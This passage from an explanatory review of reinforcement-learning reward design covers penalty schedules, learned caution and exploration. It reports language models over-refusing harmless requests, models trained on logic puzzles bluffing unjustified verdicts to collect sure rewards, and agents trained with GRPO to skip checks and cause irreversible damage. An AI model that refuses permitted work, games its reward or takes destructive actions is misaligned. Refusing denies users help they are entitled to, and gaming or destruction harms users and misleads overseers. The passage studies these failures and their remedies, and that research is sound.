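Dupty, Guo and colleagues used a penalty to discourage an agent from repeating itself in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). Their agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. Agents in this game often repeat an impossible action or walk back and forth between the same two places. Dupty and colleagues therefore subtracted one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an action led to a description the agent had already seen in that episode.

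They trained two agents with identical settings except for the penalty, and compared them after 100 training steps on 128 episodes in familiar rooms.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.68 | 6.17 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |

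The difference was larger in unfamiliar rooms, where the agent with the penalty found the object in 85.9% of episodes and the agent without it in 64.8%. The wider exploration also came before the improvement in task success, as one would expect if exploring helped the agent learn. There was only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

This penalty seems to break Li and Shi's first rule, because it punishes steps that reveal nothing new. It works because it also punishes inaction in this game. An episode continues until the agent finishes the chore or uses up its 50 steps, and an agent that stays put keeps seeing the same description. If it did so for all 49 steps after the first, its penalties would add up to more than the reward for success. The same penalty could have the opposite effect in a task that the agent can end at any time.

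### Trying again after a tool fails

An agent can also give up on a tool within a single task, by not calling it again after it returns an error. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout or a "service busy" message. The model passed if it then called the right tool correctly.

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained on clean examples of tool use and the other on examples with typing errors, decoy tools and misleading descriptions. They excluded tools that fail at run time from both kinds of training to test whether practice with other problems would carry over.

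The model recovered from the error in 41% of tests, up from 32%, while its accuracy without any disturbance stayed about the same. It gave up without another call about 240 times, down from 380. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra persistence led to new mistakes instead of successes.

The model trained on messy inputs probably failed more during training than the other model, yet it became more likely to try again. Failure in training need not make an agent cautious if trying again earns the reward. However, the test favours persistence because it gives full credit for repeating a call even after the system has refused access, a situation where a real agent might do better to stop and ask.

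A model trained only to copy clean examples, without reinforcement learning, recovered from errors in about 2% of the tests, although it handled 60% of the undisturbed tasks. Demonstrations can get a model to start using a tool, but if they contain only error-free code, as Hong and colleagues' did, they don't show it what to do when the tool fails.

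## Bringing penalties in after the agent has become competent

A penalty that suits a skilled agent can be too heavy for a beginner. A penalty schedule changes the penalty weight or cost limit during training, so designers can start leniently and become stricter as the agent improves. Automatic multipliers instead raise the penalty fastest while the agent is failing most.

Introducing penalties only after an agent has become competent has helped train both robots and language models. However, the most direct test of a lenient start used a model that learned to bluff rather than to do nothing.

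### A legged robot that learned to walk before it learned to save effort

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, and then ran it on the real machine. The robot had to follow commands for speed and direction, and training penalized effort, such as high joint torque and speed. The robot moved unnaturally when these penalties were low and stood still when they were high.

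Hwangbo and colleagues explain that standing is a good local minimum of the total cost, meaning no small change to the policy improves on it. A clumsy first step uses effort and barely helps the robot match the commanded speed. Proper walking would score much better, but the robot would have to take many clumsy steps to learn it.

They therefore multiplied every penalty, except those that measured the task itself, by a factor k that started at 0.3 and grew after each round of training:

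k ← k^0.997

Because k is below 1, raising it to a power just under 1 makes it slightly larger. It passes 0.5 after about 180 rounds and 0.9 after about 810, but never reaches 1. The starting value has to be low enough to keep the robot from standing still, and designers can check this by watching the first hundred rounds. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that many other formulas would work about as well.

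The real robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. In another test, it followed commands for five minutes without failing. But Hwangbo and colleagues do not report a measured comparison of training with the schedule and training at full penalties, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed.

Early failure probably did not cause the robot to stand still. The policy network chose target positions for the joints, so the untrained robot already stood instead of falling over. Standing still incurred the lowest penalty before the robot could walk well. This case shows that a penalty weight too high for a beginner can produce inaction even in an agent that has hardly failed.

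### Generous, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a lenient start on their logic puzzles. Call the sure reward for an unjustified verdict b, the larger reward for a valid justification r, and the model's success rate when it tries p. Trying pays better on average when pr/b is above 1. They recommend two steps:

1. Train the model at a generous reward, where pr/b is above 1, and pay only for valid justifications so that its success rate rises.
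2. Measure the new success rate, and cut the reward to the intended level once pr/b would still be above 1 there.

On the harder puzzles, the model started with a success rate of 66%, which put pr/b at 0.92 for the intended reward. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained it for 200 steps with no reward for unjustified verdicts. Its success rate rose to 77%, which put pr/b at 1.07 for the same reward. They then ran strict training three times from this model and three times from the original. The table shows how often the models gave the honest verdict on puzzles that called for it.

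| | Success rate before strict training | pr/b | Lowest honesty in each run | Honesty after 160 strict steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict from the start | 66% | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Generous phase first | 77% | 1.07 | 67–80% | 78–82% |

The difference is large, but all three runs in the second row started from the same generously trained model, which had also trained for 200 more steps. Another run suggests that the generous phase does not protect a model from every later reward cut. Bottman and Oblomkov cut the reward for the same trained model further, until pr/b was 0.93 at its new success rate. Its honesty fell to 18% by step 80 and was 38% at step 100. A model therefore seems to need enough skill for the reward it will face.

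On the easier puzzles, models recovered from the strict reward even without a generous phase, so the schedule prevented only a temporary drop in honesty to between 6% and 48%. After 100 generous steps, a model stayed between 89% and 99% honest under the same strict reward. It started bluffing again on up to about 8% of its training answers, but honest attempts usually earned more, and the share fell below 2%.

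Practice during the generous phase mattered as well as the generosity itself. When Bottman and Oblomkov used their random-reward control for that phase, the model's success rate stayed at about 76%. After the cut, its honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The recovery began with pr/b at 0.93, so waiting until the ratio passes 1 may be more careful than necessary.

These experiments tested the schedule on bluffing, not on excessive caution, but the same inequality covers both. Adding λ to the usual payoffs for a right answer, a wrong one and "I don't know" makes them 1 + λ, 0 and λ, and doesn't change which option is best. The sure reward b is now λ, and the reward r for a successful attempt is 1 + λ, so the condition pr > b becomes p(1 + λ) > λ, which is the acting threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in their experiments with "I don't know", but only with penalties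 that stayed fixed throughout training.

Some of the benefit might not carry over to caution. In the logic puzzles, the sure verdict was the right answer to many of the other puzzles, and learning to give it there initially made the model more likely to bluff. This effect had faded by the end of the generous phase. If abstaining is never the right answer, an agent can't learn to overuse it in this way, so a generous phase has no such effect to remove.

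Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work more directly about excessive caution. They describe KARL, a method for language models that separates exploration from a later stage in which the model learns when to abstain. Its developers adopted the two stages after finding that a fixed reward locked in early over-abstention. Other researchers first train classifiers without the option to abstain and add it later.

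### How high the penalty can go at each level of skill

Rearranging the acting threshold gives a limit on the penalty weight:

λ < p / (1 − p)

The table shows this limit at several success rates. At the limit, an attempt earns nothing on average, so designers need to set λ lower. If they set it at a fraction m of the limit, an attempt earns p(1 − m) on average. The last two columns use m = 1/2.

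| Success rate p | Limit on λ | Half the limit | Average payoff per attempt at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The limit becomes very sensitive to the success rate as the agent gets better. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 test attempts, the standard error of its success rate is 3 percentage points. The limit would be 6.7 at a success rate of 87% and 13.3 at 93%. If a designer sets λ at 9 based on that test, it may therefore be well over the true limit.

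When tasks differ in difficulty, the designer also has to decide which success rate to use. In the earlier trivia example, a model that answers everything is right 39% of the time, so the penalty limit is 0.64. At that penalty, answering gains points on easy questions and loses as many on hard ones, so the model can start learning to tell them apart without an overall push towards silence.

The limit rises as the model drops hard questions. If it answers only half of the hard ones, its accuracy on the questions it answers is 48%, and the limit is 0.94. If it answers only the easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time, the limit is 19, so the penalty of 4.5 from that example would no longer risk making it stop answering altogether. This suggests raising λ in line with accuracy on the questions the model chooses to answer, which the generous-then-cut experiments did not test. The designer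 would also need to check that the model still answers the easy questions, because its accuracy could be just as high if it answered only a handful of them.

### Schedules that follow the clock

The simplest schedule raises the penalty at a fixed rate, whatever the agent has learned. Suppose an agent's success rate climbs evenly from 30% to 90% over a thousand attempts, and the designers raise λ evenly from 0 to 4 over the same period. From about attempt 170 to attempt 750, λ is above the limit, p/(1 − p), which rises slowly at first and steeply later. This happens even though the final penalty is well below the final limit of 9. Halfway through, the agent succeeds 60% of the time and can tolerate a penalty of 1.5, but it faces a penalty of 2. If it responds by practising less, it improves more slowly while the penalty keeps rising.

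Agents can still become inactive when a penalty is raised gradually. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents on grid puzzles and penalized them for each cell they changed, apart from cells that were part of their goal. They raised this penalty slowly to its maximum during training. A maximum of 1 point per cell gave a reasonable balance between performance and side effects, although the agents still caused many side effects. With larger maximums, the agents tended towards inaction and never finished their tasks.

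An agent that changed only its goal cells would have lost no reward to the penalty, however high it rose, so in principle a careful agent could have stayed active. But the penalty rose on a schedule, whether or not the agents had learned to be that careful. Wainwright and Eckersley did not compare this schedule with a constant penalty, so their results don't show whether the gradual rise helped.

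*PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more successful example. It starts with two-armed robots that already know their task and trains them to avoid unsafe movements, such as poking a bottle instead of grasping it. The training included no reward for completing the task, so nothing in it would restore a skill the robot lost. Applying the full safety penalties at once made performance drop sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy moving into situations where its old skills no longer worked, so the failure was mainly forgetting rather than a learned preference for inaction.

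Their solution was to apply the penalties in equal steps, each time keeping the new policy close to the previous one. They prove a bound on how far each step can move the policy:

average KL divergence between new and old policy ≤ (increase in the share of the penalty applied) × (range of the weighted safety cost)

With ten equal steps, the bound for each step is a tenth of the bound for applying the full penalty at once. The robot therefore keeps practising in situations close to familiar ones.

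Task success rose from 45% to 73% for one of the four policies that Wu and colleagues tested, and the share of trials without a safety violation rose from 41% to 65%. The other three policies also improved on both measures. Safety and success usually went together in these tasks, since a badly aligned gripper is both unsafe and likely to fail. A similar schedule might reduce performance more where safe behaviour conflicts with finishing the task.

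Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O whose name includes the words "incrementally penalized", but its penalty grows with the size of the violation, not with training time. Let x be the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The penalty is a fixed weight times:

x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

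When the cost is below the limit, the second expression is negative, so it acts as a small reward for staying safe. This reward grows more slowly as the cost falls further. With α = 0.5, the slope is 0.37 when the cost is 0.5 below the limit and only 0.02 when it is 2 below. The agent is therefore encouraged to stay clear of the limit but has almost no added incentive to stop acting altogether.

In tests with two speed-limited robots, α = 0.5 kept costs within the limit at a reasonable reward, while α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations. IP3O applies the full penalty weight from the first update to an agent that starts far over the limit, so it does not make training more lenient for a beginner.

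### Schedules that follow skill or tighten the cost limit

A schedule tied to the agent's skill delays its changes if the agent improves slowly. Bottman and Oblomkov use one with a single cut. They mention another that keeps the reward for the safe option at a fixed multiple of the running success rate. If a successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and the multiple is below 1, attempts always earn more on average than the safe option. The designer has to keep measuring the success rate, which becomes difficult if the agent has almost stopped trying.

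Designers can also start with a loose cost limit d and tighten it in stages as the agent learns to fail less. In the earlier Lagrangian example, a beginner with a cost of 50 and a limit of 10 raised its penalty weight by 0.4 per update. With an initial limit of 45, the weight would rise by only 0.05 per update.

Schedules that tighten the limit on failures as the agent improves can mismeasure its progress. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts per episode and fails 50 times, then cuts back to 20 attempts and fails 10 times. It fails fewer times, but its success rate is still 50%. A schedule based only on total failures would treat this as improvement and tighten the limit, which would reward the agent for trying less. Tracking failures per attempt avoids this mistake.

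The last stages of tightening the limit may also reduce reward the most. Tomilin and colleagues trained separate PPOLag agents with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more between the limits of 25 and 15 than between 35 and 25.

They also tested two kinds of gradual training on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks. In the curriculum, agents spent a third of their training steps on each of the easy, medium and hard levels, in that order. The cost limit stayed the same, but the hazards or restrictions became harder to deal with. In the transfer condition, agents spent the first half of their steps on the hardest level with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and the second half with a safe training method. A third group trained directly on the hardest level.

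| Task at its hardest level | Curriculum compared with direct training | Transfer compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simple robot to goals among hazards | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | Better with every method except PPOPID | Every method except FOCOPS broke the cost limit |
| Walking on two legs past hazards | Better | Better |
| Moving a humanoid under a low ceiling | Better | No improvement |

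The walking task is the most relevant to lock-in. Agents trained under the cost limit from the start were too cautious and left part of their allowance unused. Agents that first learned without the limit used more of the allowance and performed better. Both groups trained for the same total number of steps, so extra practice cannot explain the difference, although it might in the logic puzzles. The result suggests that a better policy was available and that strict training from the start made it harder to find. It doesn't show whether the cautious agents would have found it with more training.

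### What a lenient start costs

A failure does the same harm however lightly it is penalized. The agent that climbs from 30% to 90% success over a thousand attempts fails about 400 times on the way, even if the designers set the penalty to zero. A stricter schedule might reduce that number by making the agent try less, but the agent would then also learn less. Penalty schedules are therefore most useful where failures have no serious consequences outside training.

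Simulation often provides such a place. Hwangbo and colleagues gave their robot nine days of simulated walking practice in four hours on an ordinary desktop computer. A separate policy for getting the robot back on its feet after a fall practiced for 79 simulated days.

The simulation has to be accurate enough for the skills to transfer. Hwangbo and colleagues modeled the robot's motors with a neural network trained on less than four minutes of data from the real machine. Policies trained with two simpler motor models could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. An agent that seems ready for strict penalties in simulation may therefore lack basic skills in the real world.

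Rewarding action too generously can teach an agent to act when it shouldn't. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov asked two models whether short Python programs were correct. Answering "correct" earned a sure reward, while "buggy" earned a larger one only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. At pr/b = 3, the models learned to report bugs, but they also called many correct programs buggy. One model recognized 80% of correct programs before training, but this fell to 13% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45% after 100. At pr/b = 2, the same model ended at 79%.

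On the easier logic puzzles, a ratio of 3 caused almost none of this harm, so how generous the rewards can safely be depends on the task. Bottman and Oblomkov also point out that a generous phase has to end, because extra rewards can change which policy is best.

Practice at a task may not teach an agent to do it safely. When Wainwright and Eckersley trained SafeLife agents without any penalty, side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task without becoming any safer. An initial phase with no penalty could therefore produce an agent that is skilled at the task but inexperienced at avoiding harm when the penalty is introduced. Starting with a small penalty, as Hwangbo and colleagues did, gives the agent some reason to practise both.

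Later penalties may also fail to remove what the agent learned earlier. In the robot-arm task, most agents that first trained without a cost limit were still exceeding it at the end, even though they had spent half of their training using a safe method. Agents in the curriculum did better, having faced the full cost limit from the start but with four hazards in the workspace instead of ten. Making the task easier instead of reducing the penalty let them practise avoiding hazards while they were still learning to reach the target.

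## When caution learned from early failure should be kept

Penalty schedules and the other remedies are meant to get a cautious agent acting again, which makes sense only if its caution is a mistake. Some agents have good reason to keep avoiding whatever went wrong early on, because the losses from finding out more would outweigh the benefits or because the next failure could be permanent.

### A learner that is right to give up

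In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who can choose among a few prices but doesn't know how customers will respond to them. The seller has to give up some profit now to learn which price earns the most. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that even a seller who makes this trade-off perfectly may never learn which price is best and may settle permanently on a worse one.

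Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.45 and a risky one that gives either 1 or 0. At first, the learner considers every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the risky option (a uniform prior). Rewards count for 10% less with each step (a discount factor of 0.9), so always choosing the safe option is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5.

The best strategy uses the Gittins index, the sure payment per step that would be exactly as attractive as the risky option. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, define it as the highest value, over all rules for when to stop trying, of

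(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

The learner does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. For an untried risky option, the index is about 0.70, above its average success probability of 0.5, because a first try also provides information. The index falls to 0.50 after one failure and 0.38 after two. The learner therefore switches to the safe option after two failures. It never returns, because choosing the safe option gives it no information about the risky one.

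A short calculation confirms the second try. After one failure, the average success probability is 1/3. If the next try succeeds, the average rises to 1/2 and the risky option is worth at least 5. If it fails, the learner can still take the safe option. The second try is therefore worth at least

1/3 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) + 2/3 × (0.9 × 4.5) = 4.53

which is slightly more than 4.5. After two failures, a third try is worth at most 4.44, even if a success would immediately reveal the option's exact success probability.

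The number of failures a learner should accept depends on how much it values the future. The first row of this table comes from *Gittens Index* (2019), which reprints part of Gittins's 1979 table.

| Discount factor | Index before any try | After one failure | After two failures | Initial failures before giving up | Chance of this with an option that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
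| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 4 | 0.16% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, there is thus at least a 4% chance that the learner abandons an option that succeeds 80% of the time. The full figure is a little higher because a run of failures after an early success can also make it quit. After quitting, it gives up 0.35 per step. This caution passes all three tests for lock-in.

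No other learner with the same information and discount factor does better on average. A third of all risky options fail their first two tries, and only about one in six of those is better than the safe option. The learner can't tell which ones are better without going through more failures. So one agent getting locked into caution doesn't prove that its designers trained it badly.

This defence of giving up is weaker for most training runs. An agent with a million attempts left has much more to gain from trying again, so stopping after two failures would be far too cautious.

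Harrison and colleagues show how little it costs a seller to avoid getting stuck when later sales count as much as early ones. In their example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so the result of an offer at that price doesn't help the seller learn which formula is true. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best will charge 1 when it is two thirds sure that the second formula is true, and will then keep charging it. It loses about 8% of its revenue if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified versions of this pricing rule keep the total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers arrive.

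The index values above also assume that the success probability never changes. Kudinova (2023) analysed an agent that can improve a risky option by training on it. If training is likely enough to work, the agent never quits once it has started, even after a long run without success. A beginner may therefore be wrong to give up on a skill after two failures, even though two losses would justify giving up on a slot machine.

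Skill can also change while the agent avoids the task, for example through practice on a similar one. Chakravorty and Mahajan list several conditions that make the index strategy optimal, and one is that options do not change while they are not being tried. If the agent is improving on other tasks, it may need to return to an option that it was right to abandon.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far, the worst result of a failed attempt has been a lost payment. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly.

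They considered agents with a very strong guarantee, called asymptotic optimality. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as anything could from the position it is in. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only 1,000 times and then never again.
2. Another environment could look identical up to that point but pay the highest possible reward forever after the 1,001st try. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this out.
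3. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to make the 1,001st try. The same reasoning applies to every later one.
4. If each try has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With ε = 1%, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent there could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will certainly either be destroyed or lose every way to bring about its own destruction, and they call the second outcome being incapacitated.

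The proof depends on how demanding the guarantee is. To meet it, an agent has to take seriously the possibility that the next fall off a cliff will lead to paradise, however many falls have gone badly. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He never tested the idea, but an agent with this guarantee would have to. Practical agents have no such guarantee, so the result works better as an argument against pursuing one than as a prediction about today's robots.

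"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. Take the learner with two options that picks at random with probability 1/t at step t. If each try of the risky option carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 50% after 69 tries, which take about 10⁶⁰ steps. But if the first try is always fatal, about 98% of such learners will die within 1,000 steps. Slowing exploration protects an agent from small risks much better than from actions that kill it at once.

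An agent that loses the ability to destroy itself isn't necessarily worse off, either. A fence around the cliff would also satisfy the theorem. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, and they use the word only for advanced agents that act in the real world. An agent with a narrow job may lose very little if its dangerous options are removed.

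They also describe an agent that sensibly stops exploring. It can choose an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 or one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the switch never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action early is worthwhile. Even if the agent tries it only on the first step, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 has fallen to about 1%, while another try is worthwhile only if there is at least a 9% chance that the action works right away. The agent therefore stops trying it for good and won't discover the change if the action starts giving 1 at step 150.

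As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human expert. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both its weak mentor and the agents that explore everything.

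The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee will improve on its mentor's behaviour, so some of Mentee's caution may be permanent. Mentee also inherits any danger in that behaviour. These limitations are reasonable to accept for a surgical robot, whose mentor would be a surgeon, but unnecessary for a robot in a simulator.

### Agents that forget dangers they no longer meet

Even useful caution may not last. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a DQN, the type of agent used on the island, on a simulated hill. The agent could move left or right and earned more reward the higher it stood, but falling off either edge ended the episode. It soon learned to stay away from the edges. With further training, it settled on always moving right, towards the highest reward, which took it over the edge.

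On the hill, the agent forgot about falls altogether because it had learned to avoid them. Once it stayed away from the edge, falls became a tiny share of its training data, and updates on other situations gradually changed its value estimates near the edge. A larger penalty doesn't fix this, because it has no effect once the replay buffer no longer contains any falls. On the island, by contrast, the network generalized too widely from falls.

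Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the agent puts the situations that led up to it in a danger store that it never empties, and puts earlier ones in a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both. The agent then learns from this target, where F is the predicted chance of catastrophe and λ sets how much it counts:

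target = reward + highest estimated value of the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Agents that instead replayed catastrophes more often did no better than the ordinary DQN. The warning also has to come early enough for the agent to recover. When an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, the warning sometimes came too late if the fear model predicted only a few steps ahead, so Lipton and colleagues extended its range to 20 steps.

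In three Atari games, agents with a fear model earned more reward than agents without one. They lost far fewer lives in *Asteroids* but about the same number in *Seaquest*, perhaps because risking a life there brought more points.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in danger zones, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, as on the hill, the bound reaches 1 when ε is 2.5%, so it no longer rules out losing all the reward. A strong fear is therefore guaranteed to reduce reward only slightly if the best policy spends almost no time near danger.

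Another disadvantage of a permanent danger store is that it cannot distinguish an edge that is dangerous for every agent from a situation that was dangerous only because the agent was unskilled. When a beginner drops the pole, the store marks the 20 preceding situations as dangerous, although a skilled agent could recover from many of them.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* handles this differently. Its method, MICE, fills its memory with unsafe situations that the most recent version of the policy ran into, so old mistakes drop out. It adds a cost to any situation that resembles the stored ones. If l is the distance between the current situation and a stored one, the extra cost before scaling is:

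extra cost = √(sum over the 10 nearest stored situations of 0.001 / (l² + 0.001))

The extra cost offsets the agent's tendency to underestimate danger. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four, and averages 9. MICE compares its estimates with the costs the agent incurs, and reduces the extra cost when the estimates are too high.

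In simulated tasks with a speed limit, agents trained with MICE never exceeded the cost limit during training. In navigation tasks, they broke the limit much less than agents trained with other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Caution worked better when it applied to particular places. When the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost everywhere, the agents earned less reward, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3.

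However, a memory that drops old mistakes may bring back the original problem. Once a policy becomes safe, it collects few new examples of danger, so its memory could become empty. The paper doesn't report whether agents trained with MICE return to old dangers over much longer runs.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often learn to refuse harmless ones too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this over-refusal develops. They trained three open models to imitate answers to 20,000 ordinary instructions and refusals of 1,000 harmful prompts. The trained models might refuse a harmless prompt such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

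During roughly the first half of training, the smallest model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing even ordinary questions, such as how hurricanes form. When training ended after three or four passes through the data, the models still refused 21–34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a hand-written set of requests that only look harmful. They refused even more in OR-Bench, a larger set.

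Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. The second, called DCR, used the same prompts in a separate stage before safety training. This stage pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | After adding lookalikes | With DCR | Safe responses to harmful prompts, standard training and DCR |
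|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% | 72% and 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% | 95% and 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% | 93% and 91% |

The results with DCR show that a similar model can refuse far fewer harmless requests while staying about as safe, which means much of the over-refusal served no purpose. The over-refusal also persisted through several passes of training, which makes it a plausible case of lock-in. But early failure did not cause it, because nobody penalized these models for a bad answer. Lu and colleagues argue that harmless lookalikes resemble harmful prompts so closely inside the model that learning to refuse one also raises the chance of refusing the other. Refusals spread through shared parameters, the same way the trivia model came to stop answering easy questions.

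In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) rewarded a model for considering harmful interpretations in its private reasoning, where they do no damage, and separately for ending with a safe answer. They also trained it on harmless requests so that it wouldn't refuse everything. The resulting model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested.

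The two rewards had to be kept separate. When Kim and Kumar combined them into one score for the whole response, the model's reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and its answers to those requests became less helpful.

OpenAI gave its models an alternative to refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain that earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of these models, o3, was too cautious or not cautious enough about the same question, depending on its wording. It gave full technical details when asked neutrally about igniting fireworks material, but refused when the question sounded slightly more suspicious.

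For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this choice with a reward for the answer itself. One score, s, measures how safe the answer is, and another, h, measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1:

reward = h × s

Seriously unsafe answers and unhelpful refusals both get no reward, but a general answer, or a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, can score well. Suppose the best safe response has a helpfulness of 0.6, while a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability p of being judged safe. The full answer has a higher expected reward only if p is above 0.6. This works like the acting threshold, except that the cautious option now gets some reward, and the model can increase that reward by making the option more useful.

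The OpenAI team compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using the new method and the other trained to refuse. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the new method produced safer answers. Human reviewers who compared the models on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The team also reports that the new model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. The comparison shows that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe, but not whether refusals had persisted because of early failures.

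### When average reward makes an agent careless

Training can also remove caution that an agent needs. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents harmless requests, such as changing or deleting data, that they could usually carry out directly. In a small share of cases, a hidden hazard meant that acting directly would cause permanent damage. The agent could avoid the damage by checking first, but each check slightly reduced its reward.

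The SafeTask benchmark has 1,295 tasks, with a hazard in about 12% of episodes on average. The table shows how often the agents caused harm when a hazard was present. GRPO is the common training method that raises average reward.

| Model | Before training | With an instruction to be careful | After GRPO | GRPO with penalties eight times as large | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
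| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

The untrained agents sometimes checked before acting, but GRPO trained this habit away because acting directly earned more on average. A much larger penalty barely helped, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of the increase, as in the analysis by Che and colleagues.

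Suppose acting directly gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −4 if it causes harm, while checking first gets 0.9. In a group with five direct successes, two checks and one harmful attempt, each check gets a score of +0.33. In a group with six direct successes and two checks, each check gets −1.73. Making the penalty for harm eight times as large raises the first score only to +0.37 and leaves the second unchanged. If most groups contain no harmful attempt, training keeps discouraging checks.

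TAP weights each attempt in a group in proportion to e^(−2z), where z is the attempt's reward after the usual scaling, so the worst attempts have much more influence. Refusing a task or failing to finish it also earns a low reward, so the agent can't avoid low rewards by doing nothing. Agents trained with TAP still completed 94–99% of the SafeTask tasks that had no hazard. On a second benchmark, Qwen3-8B learned to ask for permission almost every time. It caused harm in none of the hazardous episodes, compared with 86% after training with GRPO.

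Even with TAP, agents caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes on SafeTask. For OLMo-3-7B, telling the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better than TAP.

The GRPO agents learned correctly that skipping the check earned more reward on average. Dong and colleagues argue that the average is the wrong measure because users dislike rare disasters more than it reflects. This is a judgment about what users want, and it seems right for deleted files.

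### Deciding whether to keep the caution

These cases suggest that before designers try to make a cautious agent bolder, they should check whether a failure can be undone, whether the agent's skill has changed since it failed, how much reward the agent loses by being cautious, and whether it can practise safely.

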